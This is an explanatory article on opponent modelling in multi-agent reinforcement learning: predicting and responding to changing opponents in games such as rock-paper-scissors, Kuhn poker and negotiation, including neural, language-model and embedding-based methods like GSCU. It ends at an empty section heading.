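# Opponent modelling against changing opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and switching between greedy and conservative play

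## Playing against an opponent whose policy changes

Opponent modelling means predicting another agent's behaviour from its past actions. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a poker program, a football-playing robot or a person. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents share an environment and improve their play by trial and error, each with its own numerical reward. One agent's reward usually depends on what the others do, so a good prediction of their behaviour is valuable. But the others may change, and an outdated prediction can leave the agent worse off than having no prediction at all.

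*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) gives some practical examples. Electric cars may change their charging patterns, robot football teams may switch between prepared behaviours, and attackers in wildlife protection vary their habits so that guards find them harder to predict. In this literature, "opponent" means any other agent whose behaviour the learning agent does not control, which is sometimes a teammate.

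### Games, policies and returns

Researchers usually formalise the situation as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, all the agents choose their actions at once. Each agent then receives a reward that depends on the state and on everyone's actions, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Card games need an extension because each player sees only part of the state. A repeated game is the special case with a single state, so the players face the same choice each time.

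A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation may be the current state alone or the whole history of play, and the difference will matter below. An episode is one complete run of the game, such as a hand of poker or a match of 1,000 rounds. The return is the total reward that an agent collects, with later rewards counting for less if γ is below 1. For agent i, the expected return is

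J^i = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's rewards at successive steps, and E stands for the average over chance and over the random choices in everybody's policies.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against one given opponent policy. In a Nash equilibrium every agent's policy is a best response to the policies of all the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Equilibrium has a stronger meaning in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Write J(π, σ) for the return of an agent with policy π against an opponent with policy σ. The minimax value of the game is

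v = max over π of (min over σ of J(π, σ)),

which is the most that the agent can guarantee on average, whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium policy secures this amount. The exploitability of a policy π is the distance by which its worst opponent can push it below the guarantee, or v − min over σ of J(π, σ). An equilibrium policy therefore has exploitability zero.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. If a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the agent's rewards are as follows.

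| Agent's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The minimax value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and a player secures it by playing each move with probability one third. Suppose the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Paper then wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 a game. Rock averages 0 and scissors averages -0.25, so paper is the best response. Uniform play still averages 0, as it does against any opponent.

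If the opponent now switches to always playing scissors, paper loses 1 per game, and 25 games are enough to lose the profit from a hundred. "Always paper" has exploitability 1, the highest possible in this game, although it was the right response to the opponent before the change.

The gap between safe and profitable play is large in practice. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) test agents against 43 hand-written programs from two competitions of the early 2000s, in episodes of 1,000 games. Uniform random play averages 0 points an episode. The best program, Greenberg, averages 288 by predicting its opponents. A program that always plays rock loses 610 on average, and loses all 1,000 to the opponent that exploits it most.

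### Kuhn poker

Many experiments on opponent modelling use a miniature poker game that Harold Kuhn devised in 1950. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. The two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may check (pass) or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may check or bet, and the first player must call or fold in response to a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

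The second player has the advantage of seeing the first player's move. The game's minimax value to the first player is −1/18, so a first player who plays safely loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent. The equilibrium also requires the second player to bluff, betting one time in three when holding the jack and facing a check.

Kuhn poker suits this research partly because, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note, two or three parameters can summarise each player's strategy. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, some information stays hidden after a round, because a player who folds never sees the opponent's card and so never learns whether the bet was a bluff. The agent must infer the opponent's policy from actions, often without knowing the reasons for them.

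### How other agents make the environment nonstationary

From one agent's viewpoint, the other agents are part of the environment. If their policies stay fixed, the agent can treat their action probabilities as another source of chance, like the shuffle of a deck, and the game becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) makes this reduction for two-player poker and points out that the resulting problem is specific to the opponent, because a different opponent changes the probabilities of what happens next.

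When an opponent changes its policy during play, those probabilities change too, which makes the environment nonstationary. Lin and colleagues express this as an inequality, in which the return of an unchanged policy can differ between the opponents' policies at one moment and their policies at the next. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of paper falls from +0.25 to −1 when the opponent switches to scissors, even though the payoffs and the agent's own play stay the same. Standard single-agent algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge under these conditions.

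An agent using fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, can lose many games after its opponent changes policy. The agent counts the opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays the best response. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each for 1,000 games, then switches to only scissors. At the switch, the agent has counted about 500 rocks, 250 papers and 250 scissors. After n more games, the score against these counts, measured as wins minus losses, is n for rock and 250 − n for paper. The agent therefore keeps playing paper for about 125 games and loses them all, which takes away half of the roughly 250 points it had won. If it remembered only the last 20 games, it would switch to rock after about three losses.

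### Four kinds of change

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort opponents into those that don't adapt, those that adapt slowly and those that adapt abruptly. The cause of a change also matters, because an agent can affect some changes through its own play but not others. Four kinds of change are worth distinguishing.

An opponent may switch among fixed policies, playing each for a while, as in the example above. It is stationary between switches, so the agent's observations remain valid until the next switch and become useful again if the opponent returns to the same policy. The main difficulty is detecting when the opponent has switched.

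Gradual drift has no such moment. If the 50-25-25 opponent shifts one percentage point from rock to scissors with every game, the expected reward of paper falls by 0.02 each time. It reaches zero after about twelve games and −0.25 after 25, though the opponent's play never looks different from one game to the next.

A learning opponent changes its policy to increase its own return. After each batch of games, it typically adjusts the policy's parameters slightly in whatever direction has recently increased that return. How its policy changes therefore depends on how the agent plays. If the agent keeps winning with paper, scissors starts to earn the opponent a higher return, so the opponent learns to play scissors and paper stops winning. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, distinguish naive learners of this sort from reasoning learners, which also anticipate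 what the agent will do.

Finally, an opponent may react directly to the agent's play rather than learn slowly. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) relates such responses to active nonstationarity. Copybot, a program in Lanctot and colleagues' collection, always plays the move that would have beaten the agent's previous one, so it plays scissors after the agent plays paper. Such reactions also make success harder to measure, because the opponent would have moved differently if the agent had chosen differently. Policy regret is the measure that accounts for this.

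Whether Copybot's policy changes depends on what counts as a situation. An agent that only tallies moves sees Copybot's behaviour shift whenever its own does. An agent whose model includes the previous round sees a fixed rule and can beat it every time. For example, after playing paper, it expects scissors and plays rock. A program that cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order also looks like a uniform player in the tallies, although its next move is completely predictable from its last. Some apparent nonstationarity is therefore a shortcoming of the opponent model that a longer memory removes. A learning opponent is much harder to model this way, because its current policy may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

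Real opponents also combine the four. Several of the rock-paper-scissors programs keep a set of fixed policies and use whichever is currently the most profitable, so they switch policies in reaction to how the other player plays. Theorists have tried to measure how much an opponent changes, regardless of the cause. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures, the number of times the opponent switches policy and a kind of variance of its policies over time. Its bound on the learner's losses improves when either is small. Having both is useful because a slowly drifting opponent may change its policy in every episode and still stay close to its original one.

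Most experiments use opponents that are fixed or that switch on a schedule. Early methods assumed fixed play, according to *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and later ones learned to track an opponent and switch policies in response. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) found that even this later work was limited to opponents that change in distinct steps and stay fixed in between. Some experiments still use fixed opponents. Murgoci and colleagues adopt "the standard assumption that flawed opponents do not adapt" for their hand-written opponents, although they also train against frozen earlier versions of their own agent, which do respond to the history of play. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) tests its learner online in 4,680 plays against one fixed opponent in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck.

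In experiments where the opponent changes, the experimenters have usually scripted the change in advance. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) includes a Kuhn poker opponent that plays at random for 100 hands and then plays a best response for 900. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most, with two abrupt changes of style, a drift over 20 to 40 hands, and a bait-and-switch, but it also fixes the hand at which the change comes. A fixed schedule makes comparison fair because every method faces the same change at the same time, but it also prevents the agent's play from triggering or delaying the change. Good results against a scheduled switch are therefore only weak evidence of how a method would perform against opponents that learn.

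### What to believe and how far to act on it

The agent must first decide what to believe about the opponent, given a record that may be short or out of date. Suppose the last 20 games of rock-paper-scissors contain ten rocks, five papers and five scissors, which exactly matches the frequencies of the 50-25-25 opponent. A uniform player, against whom there is nothing to gain, would also produce ten or more rocks in 20 games about 9% of the time. If the opponent were fixed, a longer record would distinguish the two. If the opponent may have changed, the older games could be misleading, so the agent has to balance the amount of data against how recent it is.

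The agent must also decide how far to act on its belief. It can follow a greedy policy, which responds as well as possible to the current opponent model, and accept the loss if the model is wrong. Or it can follow a conservative policy, such as uniform play in rock-paper-scissors, whose worst result is known beforehand. This decision is separate from deciding what to believe. An agent may think 50-25-25 is the most likely explanation of the record and still decide that gaining 0.25 per game doesn't justify the risk of losing 1.

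In *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) propose a method called GSCU. During play, GSCU computes a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible opponent policies, and chooses between a greedy policy and a fixed conservative one. It makes this choice with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which repeatedly selects among options whose rewards may change arbitrarily.

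## How agents predict other agents' actions and goals

Lin and colleagues write an opponent model as a function m that maps the history of play h to an estimate of the opponent's policy. The agent's policy then takes both h and m(h) as inputs. A model can also predict something narrower than a whole policy, such as the opponent's next move or goal. Models differ mainly in how much they assume about the opponent. Stronger assumptions let an agent predict from fewer observations, but they also create more ways for the prediction to fail.

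### Counting past actions

Fictitious play, which predicts each action at its past frequency, assumes very little about the opponent. It works badly at the start, because a single rock makes the agent certain of rock. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, soften the early predictions with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible action frequencies. In practice, the agent starts with a pretend count α for each action and adds the real count h. The predicted probability of action b is then

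P(b) = (α_b + h_b) / (sum of α + h over all actions).

Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors starts with a pretend count of 1 for each move, and the opponent then plays six rocks, three papers and one scissors. The totals are 7, 4 and 2, so the agent predicts rock with probability 7/13, paper with 4/13 and scissors with 2/13. The expected reward of paper is 7/13 − 2/13, or about 0.38, compared with −0.15 for rock and −0.23 for scissors. Without the pretend counts, paper's expected reward would be 0.5. With pretend counts of 10 each, it would be only 0.125, because the agent would need more evidence to move away from a uniform prediction.

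In games with several steps, the agent must also know where each pair of moves leads. Gallego and colleagues use Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the return that follows an action. Their agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) for every state s, own action a and opponent action b, and averages over the opponent's predicted moves:

Q(s, a) = Σ_b P(b | s) Q(s, a, b).

The agent usually picks the action with the highest average and occasionally tries a random one. Gallego and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the opponent's policy stays fixed.

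An agent can track a changing opponent by multiplying all its counts of the opponent's past actions by a factor λ below 1 before adding each new observation. The counts then add up to about 1/(1 − λ) observations, which is five when λ is 0.8. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each for 1,000 games, then switches to only scissors, plain fictitious play loses about 125 games before it changes to rock. An agent with λ = 0.8 would typically change after one or two. However, its estimates are noisier. Against an opponent that keeps playing rock half the time, the agent's estimate of that frequency would have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so it would often choose the wrong response.

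Gallego and colleagues tested the forgetful agent in a game with two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. The adversary tracks the agent's recent choices and puts the +50 in the box the agent seems less likely to choose. A standard Q-learner, which has no model of the adversary, ended near −20. The forgetful agent reached about 0, the same as choosing at random. It did no better because the adversary's move depended on the agent's own recent choices, which the agent's counts left out.

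An agent can include some of this dependence in its counts. Gallego and colleagues suggest a weighted average of three predictions, one based on the agent's previous action, one on the opponent's previous action and one on the current state. That would be enough to beat Copybot, whose move depends only on the agent's last one. Opponents with longer memories are harder to model. An agent can represent such an opponent as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states. But *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, notes that learning such a machine from observed play is NP-complete even approximately, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting also works only if situations repeat, and in a football match the same position may never occur twice.

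### Neural networks that take the opponent into account

A neural network can apply what it has learned in one position to similar ones. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the first neural-network opponent models, the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON). It extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action from the state. DRON adds a second network that takes hand-made statistics about the opponent as input. In a small football game, these included how often the opponent made each kind of move, its latest move, and how often the agent had lost the ball to it.

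The second network compresses the statistics into a short vector. It doesn't have to predict the opponent's moves, because training keeps whatever information helps to estimate returns. In the simpler version of DRON, the vector joins the description of the state, and the last layers work out the returns from both. The other version has K separate "experts", each with its own estimate of the returns, and the opponent's vector sets their weights:

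Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a).

Each expert can then specialise in one type of opponent. Later methods learn such vectors, or embeddings, from recorded play instead of hand-made statistics.

The football opponent either attacked or defended, chosen at random before each game. An ordinary DQN averaged a reward of 0.616, the simpler DRON 0.660 and the DRON with experts 0.675. The gain came from games against the attacker, where DQN earned 0.811 and both DRONs about 0.87. Against the defender, all three earned about 0.49. A DQN trained only against the attacker earned 0.897 against it, so the opponent features recovered most of the reward that DQN lost by training against both types.

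He and colleagues also tried training the second network to predict the opponent's next action. This raised the simpler version's score to 0.672 but lowered the score of the version with experts to 0.664. Learning to predict an opponent's actions evidently does not always help an agent learn to respond to them.

The hand-made statistics limited DRON to games that its designers understood well. Hong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced them with images of the last twelve moments of play. In their network, DPIQN, one branch predicts the other agent's next action while another estimates the returns. The network multiplies the features from the two branches together, so the predicted policy affects the value of each of the agent's own actions. Training minimises

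L = L_Q / √L_PI + L_PI,

where L_Q is the error in the returns and L_PI the error in the predicted actions. While the predictions are poor, L_PI is large and the returns count for little, so the network concentrates on predicting the other agent first.

In a similar football game, DPIQN averaged 0.999 and DQN averaged −0.063. Hong and colleagues then made the opponent switch between attack and defence every 4 to 10 steps, which it had never done within a game during training. DPIQN still averaged 0.909, and a version with a longer memory averaged 0.947. The agents had faced both modes in training, so the test covered new timing but not new behaviour.

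It is also unclear how much of DPIQN's lead came from predicting the opponent. Versions without the prediction error or its adaptive weighting reached the same training reward of about 0.8, but more slowly. DQN may have scored poorly partly because learning from images is difficult, since He and colleagues' DQN did far better in much the same game with coordinates as input.

An agent can also use its predictions to guide a search through possible future moves. The agent in *BRExIt* (2022) learns to predict its opponent's moves as an extra training task, then uses the predictions in this search.

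### Inferring goals

An agent can predict its partner's next action fairly well and still fail to identify its partner's goal. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) found this in a cooperative game in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents collect coins of three colours on a grid, and each has a secret target colour. They share a reward that rises with the number of coins collected in either target colour and falls with the number in the third colour. Agents using action-prediction networks, including one adapted from DRON, correctly predicted their partner's next action about half the time, out of five possible actions. Yet they collected as many coins of the harmful colour as of their partner's target colour.

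A goal is more useful than a list of actions because it predicts behaviour in states the agent has not yet observed. If the agent knows that its partner wants orange coins, and knows how a competent player collects them, it can predict the partner's path on a new grid. Inferring a goal also takes less evidence than inferring a policy, because there are far fewer goals than policies. Suppose a player who wants orange would step left with probability 0.7, and a player who wants either of the other colours would do so with probability 0.2. Two steps left are then about twelve times as likely from a player who wants orange as from one who wants either of the other colours.

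Self Other-Modeling, a method by Raileanu and colleagues, uses the agent's own policy as the model of a competent player. The policy network takes three inputs: the positions on the grid, the player's own goal, and an estimate of the other player's goal. To infer the other player's goal, the agent runs the network from that player's position, with a guessed goal in place of its own. It then adjusts the guess in ten small steps to make the other player's actual move more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed during the episode. To choose its next move, the agent runs the network from its own position, with the improved guess as the other player's goal.

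With Self Other-Modeling, agents collected clearly more of their partner's coins than harmful ones. In a competitive game where two players needed some of the same scarce ingredients, agents using the method won 75–80% of games against agents that didn't infer goals. Across three games, they identified the other player's goal correctly in 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and ingredient games, they made four fifths of their correct identifications within the first five steps.

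The gain was smaller in the third game, where one agent had to hold a door open for the other. Each agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to model its partner's. The method relies on the other player acting as the agent would with the same goal, so the agent may infer the wrong goal if the other player is clumsy or, in a competitive game, deliberately misleading. Goals also stayed fixed within each episode, and Raileanu and colleagues left partners with changing strategies to future work.

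Later methods infer subgoals, the intermediate states that an opponent is heading for. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a method that predicts subgoals from the opponent's past path and adapts to unknown opponents better than action prediction does. This may be because different opponents often share subgoals, such as reaching the ball, even when their moves differ. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) notes that an earlier subgoal method needs to see the full state. Its own method predicts where the opponent is heading from a partial view. It trains the predictor in hindsight, using the opponent's eventual outcome as the correct answer for earlier observations.

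### Predicting what the other agent predicts

Self Other-Modeling assumes that the partner has already worked out the agent's goal. When the agent puts itself in its partner's place, it uses its own true goal as the partner's estimate of that goal. This simplification matters against a clever opponent that makes its own predictions about the agent. Those predictions may be wrong, so the agent needs to model them too.

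Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has mostly played rock. A level-0 model predicts more rock, so the agent should play paper. A level-1 model predicts that the opponent will expect paper and play scissors, so the agent should play rock. A level-2 model predicts that the opponent will expect rock and play paper, and a level-3 model predicts rock again. The agent can't tell from the observations so far which level to stop at.

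Yu and colleagues handle this with model-based opponent modelling (MBOM), which computes several levels and compares them with the opponent's actual play. MBOM first fits a level-0 model to the opponent's observed actions. The agent then simulates the game with a learned model of the environment, playing its response to the level-0 opponent and searching for the opponent's best reply. Training the opponent model further on those replies gives level 1, and repeating the process gives higher levels.

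MBOM combines the levels with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each level's weight by the probability that level assigned to the opponent's latest action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, suppose three levels start with equal weights and assign scissors probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the opponent then plays scissors, the second level's weight rises from one third to 0.8. In practice, MBOM averages over recent moves, so the weights change more gradually. The agent's policy takes the combined prediction of the opponent's action as an input.

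In 2021, Yu and colleagues tested MBOM as a football goalkeeper facing one shooter. It won 59.5% of games against shooters with fixed policies, 51.3% against shooters that were learning, and 64.2% against shooters that also predicted the goalkeeper's actions. The best of the four comparison methods won 44.4%, 36.6% and 31.1% respectively. With only the level-0 model, MBOM did about as well against fixed shooters but worse against the other two kinds, so the extra levels helped only when the opponent was adapting.

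More levels also add more error, because each one builds on the imperfect model below it. Yu and colleagues' bound on the total error grows with the number of levels. The simulation requires the opponent's rewards. In a zero-sum game, these are the agent's own rewards with the sign reversed, but in other games MBOM assumes that the agent can observe them while it collects training data.

Overestimating how deeply an opponent reasons can harm an agent as much as underestimating it. In the two-box game, where counting earned about 0, Gallego and colleagues also tried an agent that models the adversary as a learner responding to the agent's own choices. It earned around 40 out of a possible 50, even though the adversary did not learn quite as the model assumed. An agent one level higher beat a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a simpler level-1 opponent, because it assumed the opponent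 reasoned more deeply than it did. The problem went away when the agent kept both models and counted how often each predicted correctly.

A later version of their paper compares this mixed approach with MBOM in matching pennies, a game in which each player picks one of two moves and the agent wins if the picks match. Both methods earned about 0.45 per round against a fixed opponent. Against an opponent that predicted the agent's moves, the mixed approach earned 0.86 and MBOM 0.14. Matching pennies is much simpler than the football task, so these results don't settle which method works better in general.

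Recursive modelling can also lead both players to the worst outcome. In the game of Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both lose 4 points if neither does. Gallego and colleagues paired a level-2 agent with LOQA, a learning algorithm that tries to steer its opponent's learning. The agent expected LOQA to give way, but LOQA never did, and both lost 4 points. An agent that weighed several opponent models recognised the situation and gave way, losing 2 points.

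### Language models as opponent models

Large language models have learned from a lot of text about how people bargain and bluff, so they might be able to predict an opponent from only a few games. But showing them the record of earlier games is often not enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a sale 20 times, with the earlier negotiations in view. With most combinations of prompts, the agent's rewards in the last five negotiations were about the same as in the first five.

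One method adapts fictitious play to negotiation, where counting the opponent's past actions is useless because the same message rarely appears twice. A language model summarises the opponent's habits from earlier negotiations and then plays the opponent's part. Another model proposes five strategies for the agent's next message. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation for each strategy and sends the message with the highest simulated reward. The method does not change the models' weights.

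In one of the two test games, a seller with a cost of 43 bargains with a buyer whose budget is 63, so a deal divides 20 between them. Neither knows the other's figure. In the other game, each player starts with 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of a resource it values at 2.5 each. The other player's holdings and values are reversed. If both players traded away all 25 units of the resource they value less, the value of each player's holdings would rise from 25 to 75. The opponents were language models that also saw the full history, so their behaviour could change from round to round.

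The table compares opponent simulation with a simpler method in which a model scores the candidate messages without simulating the opponent. The figures are gains over the same language model's ordinary play, averaged over ten runs.

| Language model | Method | Buyer | Seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simulation | +3.0 | +2.8 | +30.7 | +1.9 |
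| Claude Sonnet 4 | Scoring only | +0.7 | +2.1 | +20.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3 | Simulation | +10.0 | +18.5 | +9.0 | +29.7 |
| Qwen3 | Scoring only | +4.1 | +18.1 | −0.1 | +24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | Simulation | +4.8 | +14.7 | +13.3 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | Scoring only | −1.8 | +10.6 | −3.8 | +9.6 |

Simulation did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though several differences are within the reported uncertainty. For Qwen3 as a seller, nearly all of the gain came without simulating the opponent. Liu and colleagues also tried prompting the model to imagine the simulations within a single long answer, but this usually worked less well than running them separately.

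How well simulation works depends on the quality of the opponent model. Liu and colleagues prove that, with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, the simulated value of a plan differs from its true value by at most the sum of the model's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. With five turns left and an error of 0.05 on each, the simulated value could therefore be off by up to 0.25. In their tests, the simulations became more accurate as the record grew. But the model imitates the opponent's average behaviour over all earlier rounds, so its predictions could be wrong after an abrupt change, as they are in fictitious play.

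*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) structures the language model's predictions more explicitly, using a graph that leads from what is observable to the opponent's possible beliefs and then to its action. The name stands for Structured Opponent Modeling, and the method is unrelated to Self Other-Modeling, which has the same initials. After each of the opponent's moves, the language model suggests reasons for it. The system adds these reasons to the graph, merges duplicates and keeps the ones that recur most often. To predict the next move, the language model works through the graph step by step, using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

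Cao and colleagues tested Structured Opponent Modeling with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one game, players choose numbers from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. Agents using the method won 53% of the time on average across seven kinds of opponent, against 45% for a method based on levels of reasoning and 35% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, agents using it survived an average of 7.8 rounds, compared with 7.1 for the best alternative.

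Adding the components one at a time showed that, as in the coin game, average accuracy was a poor guide to how useful the predictions were. A basic graph linking observations directly to actions cut the prediction error from 43.0% to 30.4% but raised the win rate only from 4% to 19%. Including the opponent's possible beliefs cut the error by just another 3.3 points but raised the win rate to 51%. The complete system reached an error of 25.3% and a win rate of 61%.

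Cao and colleagues froze the graph after five practice episodes, so the main comparisons don't measure how well the method follows a changing opponent. In a separate test with continued updates, the error fell steadily over the episodes, but the opponent was a plain language model with no special reasoning method. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the links in the graph are not verified causes. A correct prediction can come from a wrong explanation, and the system would still save that explanation as an example.

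An agent could avoid much of this guesswork by reading the opponent's policy directly. Neural network weights are poorly suited to this because there may be millions of them, and reordering the network's internal units changes the order of the weights without changing the behaviour. Lin and colleagues therefore write policies as computer programs. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and the results of trial games. The two sides take turns, each responding to the other's latest program.

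The idea comes from program equilibrium, a concept in game theory in which programs choose their actions after reading each other's code. Access to the code can even end the regress of mutual prediction. Lin and colleagues give the example of FairBot, which cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will find such proofs and cooperate. Lin and colleagues' language models interpret the code informally, without proofs.

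In experiments with OpenAI's o4-mini, the programs quickly found the best joint outcome in three small coordination games. They were much less stable in a game where two agents must collect food together, and performance dropped in the later revisions. All of these tasks reward cooperation, so both sides have a reason to share their code. In poker, agents have a strong reason to keep their code secret, so each one still has to infer its opponent's policy from play.

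## Training a single policy to respond to many opponents

An agent that knows its opponent's policy still needs a good response to it. Finding one by reinforcement learning can take thousands of games, and by then the match may be over or the opponent may have changed. Most recent methods therefore train the response before play, against a set of example opponents. During play, the agent only has to recognise what kind of opponent it faces.

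### One response for each opponent

An older design stores a separate best response for each known opponent. In 2013, for example, Nolan Bard and colleagues trained several counter-strategies against fixed opponents and used a bandit algorithm to choose among them during play (described in Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*).

Training a separate response to each opponent takes more computation with every opponent added. Even in Kuhn poker, where each player's strategy has only two or three parameters, covering ten values of each parameter would take 100 or 1,000 responses. Most games need many more parameters.

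The stored responses can also fail against an opponent that lies between two known ones. Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors has trained against opponents A and B below, then meets C, whose move frequencies are halfway between theirs.

| Opponent | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% | Paper | +0.30 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 60% | Rock | +0.30 |
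| C | 25% | 40% | 35% | Scissors | +0.15 |

Both stored responses lose to C, paper by an average of 0.10 per game and rock by 0.05, so the agent would do better to play at random.

A single network that takes a description of the opponent as an extra input can vary its response gradually from one opponent to the next. It can also reuse skills that work against every opponent, such as controlling the ball in football. But a network trained only against A and B would be no more likely to play scissors than the stored responses are, so it also needs to train against opponents that resemble C.

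### GSCU's embeddings and response policy

GSCU uses a single response policy of this kind and describes the opponent with an embedding. In the code that Fu and colleagues published, one program first generates data about the opponents, another uses the data to train an embedding model called Policy2Emb, and a third then trains the response policy using the trained encoder.

Policy2Emb is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. When this type of model is used for opponents, the encoder takes in data about one opponent's policy, such as its actions in a range of situations. It outputs a probability distribution over embeddings, usually as a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the embedding. The decoder takes an embedding drawn from this distribution and predicts the opponent's action in a given situation. Because the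 embedding contains only a few numbers, the encoder has to keep the features of the policy most useful for prediction.

The standard objective for a variational autoencoder, written for opponents, is to maximise

E[Σ_t log p(a_t | s_t, z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here x is the data about the opponent, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over embeddings z, and p(a_t | s_t, z) is the probability the decoder gives to the opponent's actual action a_t in situation s_t. E is the average over embeddings drawn from q, so the first part rewards accurate predictions. The second part penalises q for differing from N(0, I), which is a bell curve centred on zero for each number in the embedding. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ.

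The penalty discourages the encoder from recording details that barely improve the predictions. For the opponent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, predicting these frequencies instead of one third each raises the log-probability by about 0.06 per move. If the embedding is a single number, an encoder output with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.82. With ten recorded moves, the gain is at most 0.59, which is less than the penalty, but with 20 moves it can reach 1.18. The penalty also keeps the embeddings of different opponents close together, so a point between two of them is more likely to represent a sensible policy.

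The response policy then learns by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible on average across the training opponents. With K opponents σ₁ to σ_K and embeddings z₁ to z_K, the goal is to maximise

(1/K) Σ_k J(π(· | s, z_k), σ_k),

where π is the agent's policy and J its expected return. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes an earlier version of this procedure. At the start of each episode, the program picks an opponent at random from the training set. The agent's input is its own observation together with an embedding drawn from the encoder's distribution, so it can learn to act differently in the same position against different opponents.

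GSCU's agent needs the decoder during play, but not for training the response. The decoder gives the probability of an observed action under any candidate embedding, and the agent uses these probabilities to update its posterior over possible opponents.

A policy trained in this way may fall well short of a true best response. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortfall in two small poker games. It used embeddings from neural population learning, in which one network represents a population of policies, each with its own embedding. In Leduc hold'em, a response policy that received the right embedding earned 0.260 per game, compared with 0.080 for one trained with random embeddings. True best responses would have averaged 0.924, so the right embedding closed only about a fifth of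 the gap between random embeddings and best responses. In Kuhn poker, the response policy earned 0.085 with the right embedding and 0.038 with random embeddings, compared with 0.179 for true best responses.

### Inferring the embedding from what the agent sees

An encoder that takes in the opponent's actions is of little use if the agent can't see those actions. Fu and colleagues used Kuhn poker and a chase game called predator-prey, in which an agent with limited vision may lose sight of the others. For the limited-vision version of the game, they refer users of their code to LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling).

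*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces LIAM. Its encoder receives only the agent's own observations and actions so far, and updates the embedding at every step. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from that embedding. This teaches the encoder to infer the other agent's behaviour from the agent's own experience. During play, the agent uses only the encoder, so it can act without the other agent's data.

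In poker, for example, the training program can reveal the opponent's folded cards, even though the agent will never see them in a real game. The encoder can then learn which betting patterns usually go with weak cards. This works only if the designers can record both sides of the training games.

### Learning from recorded games

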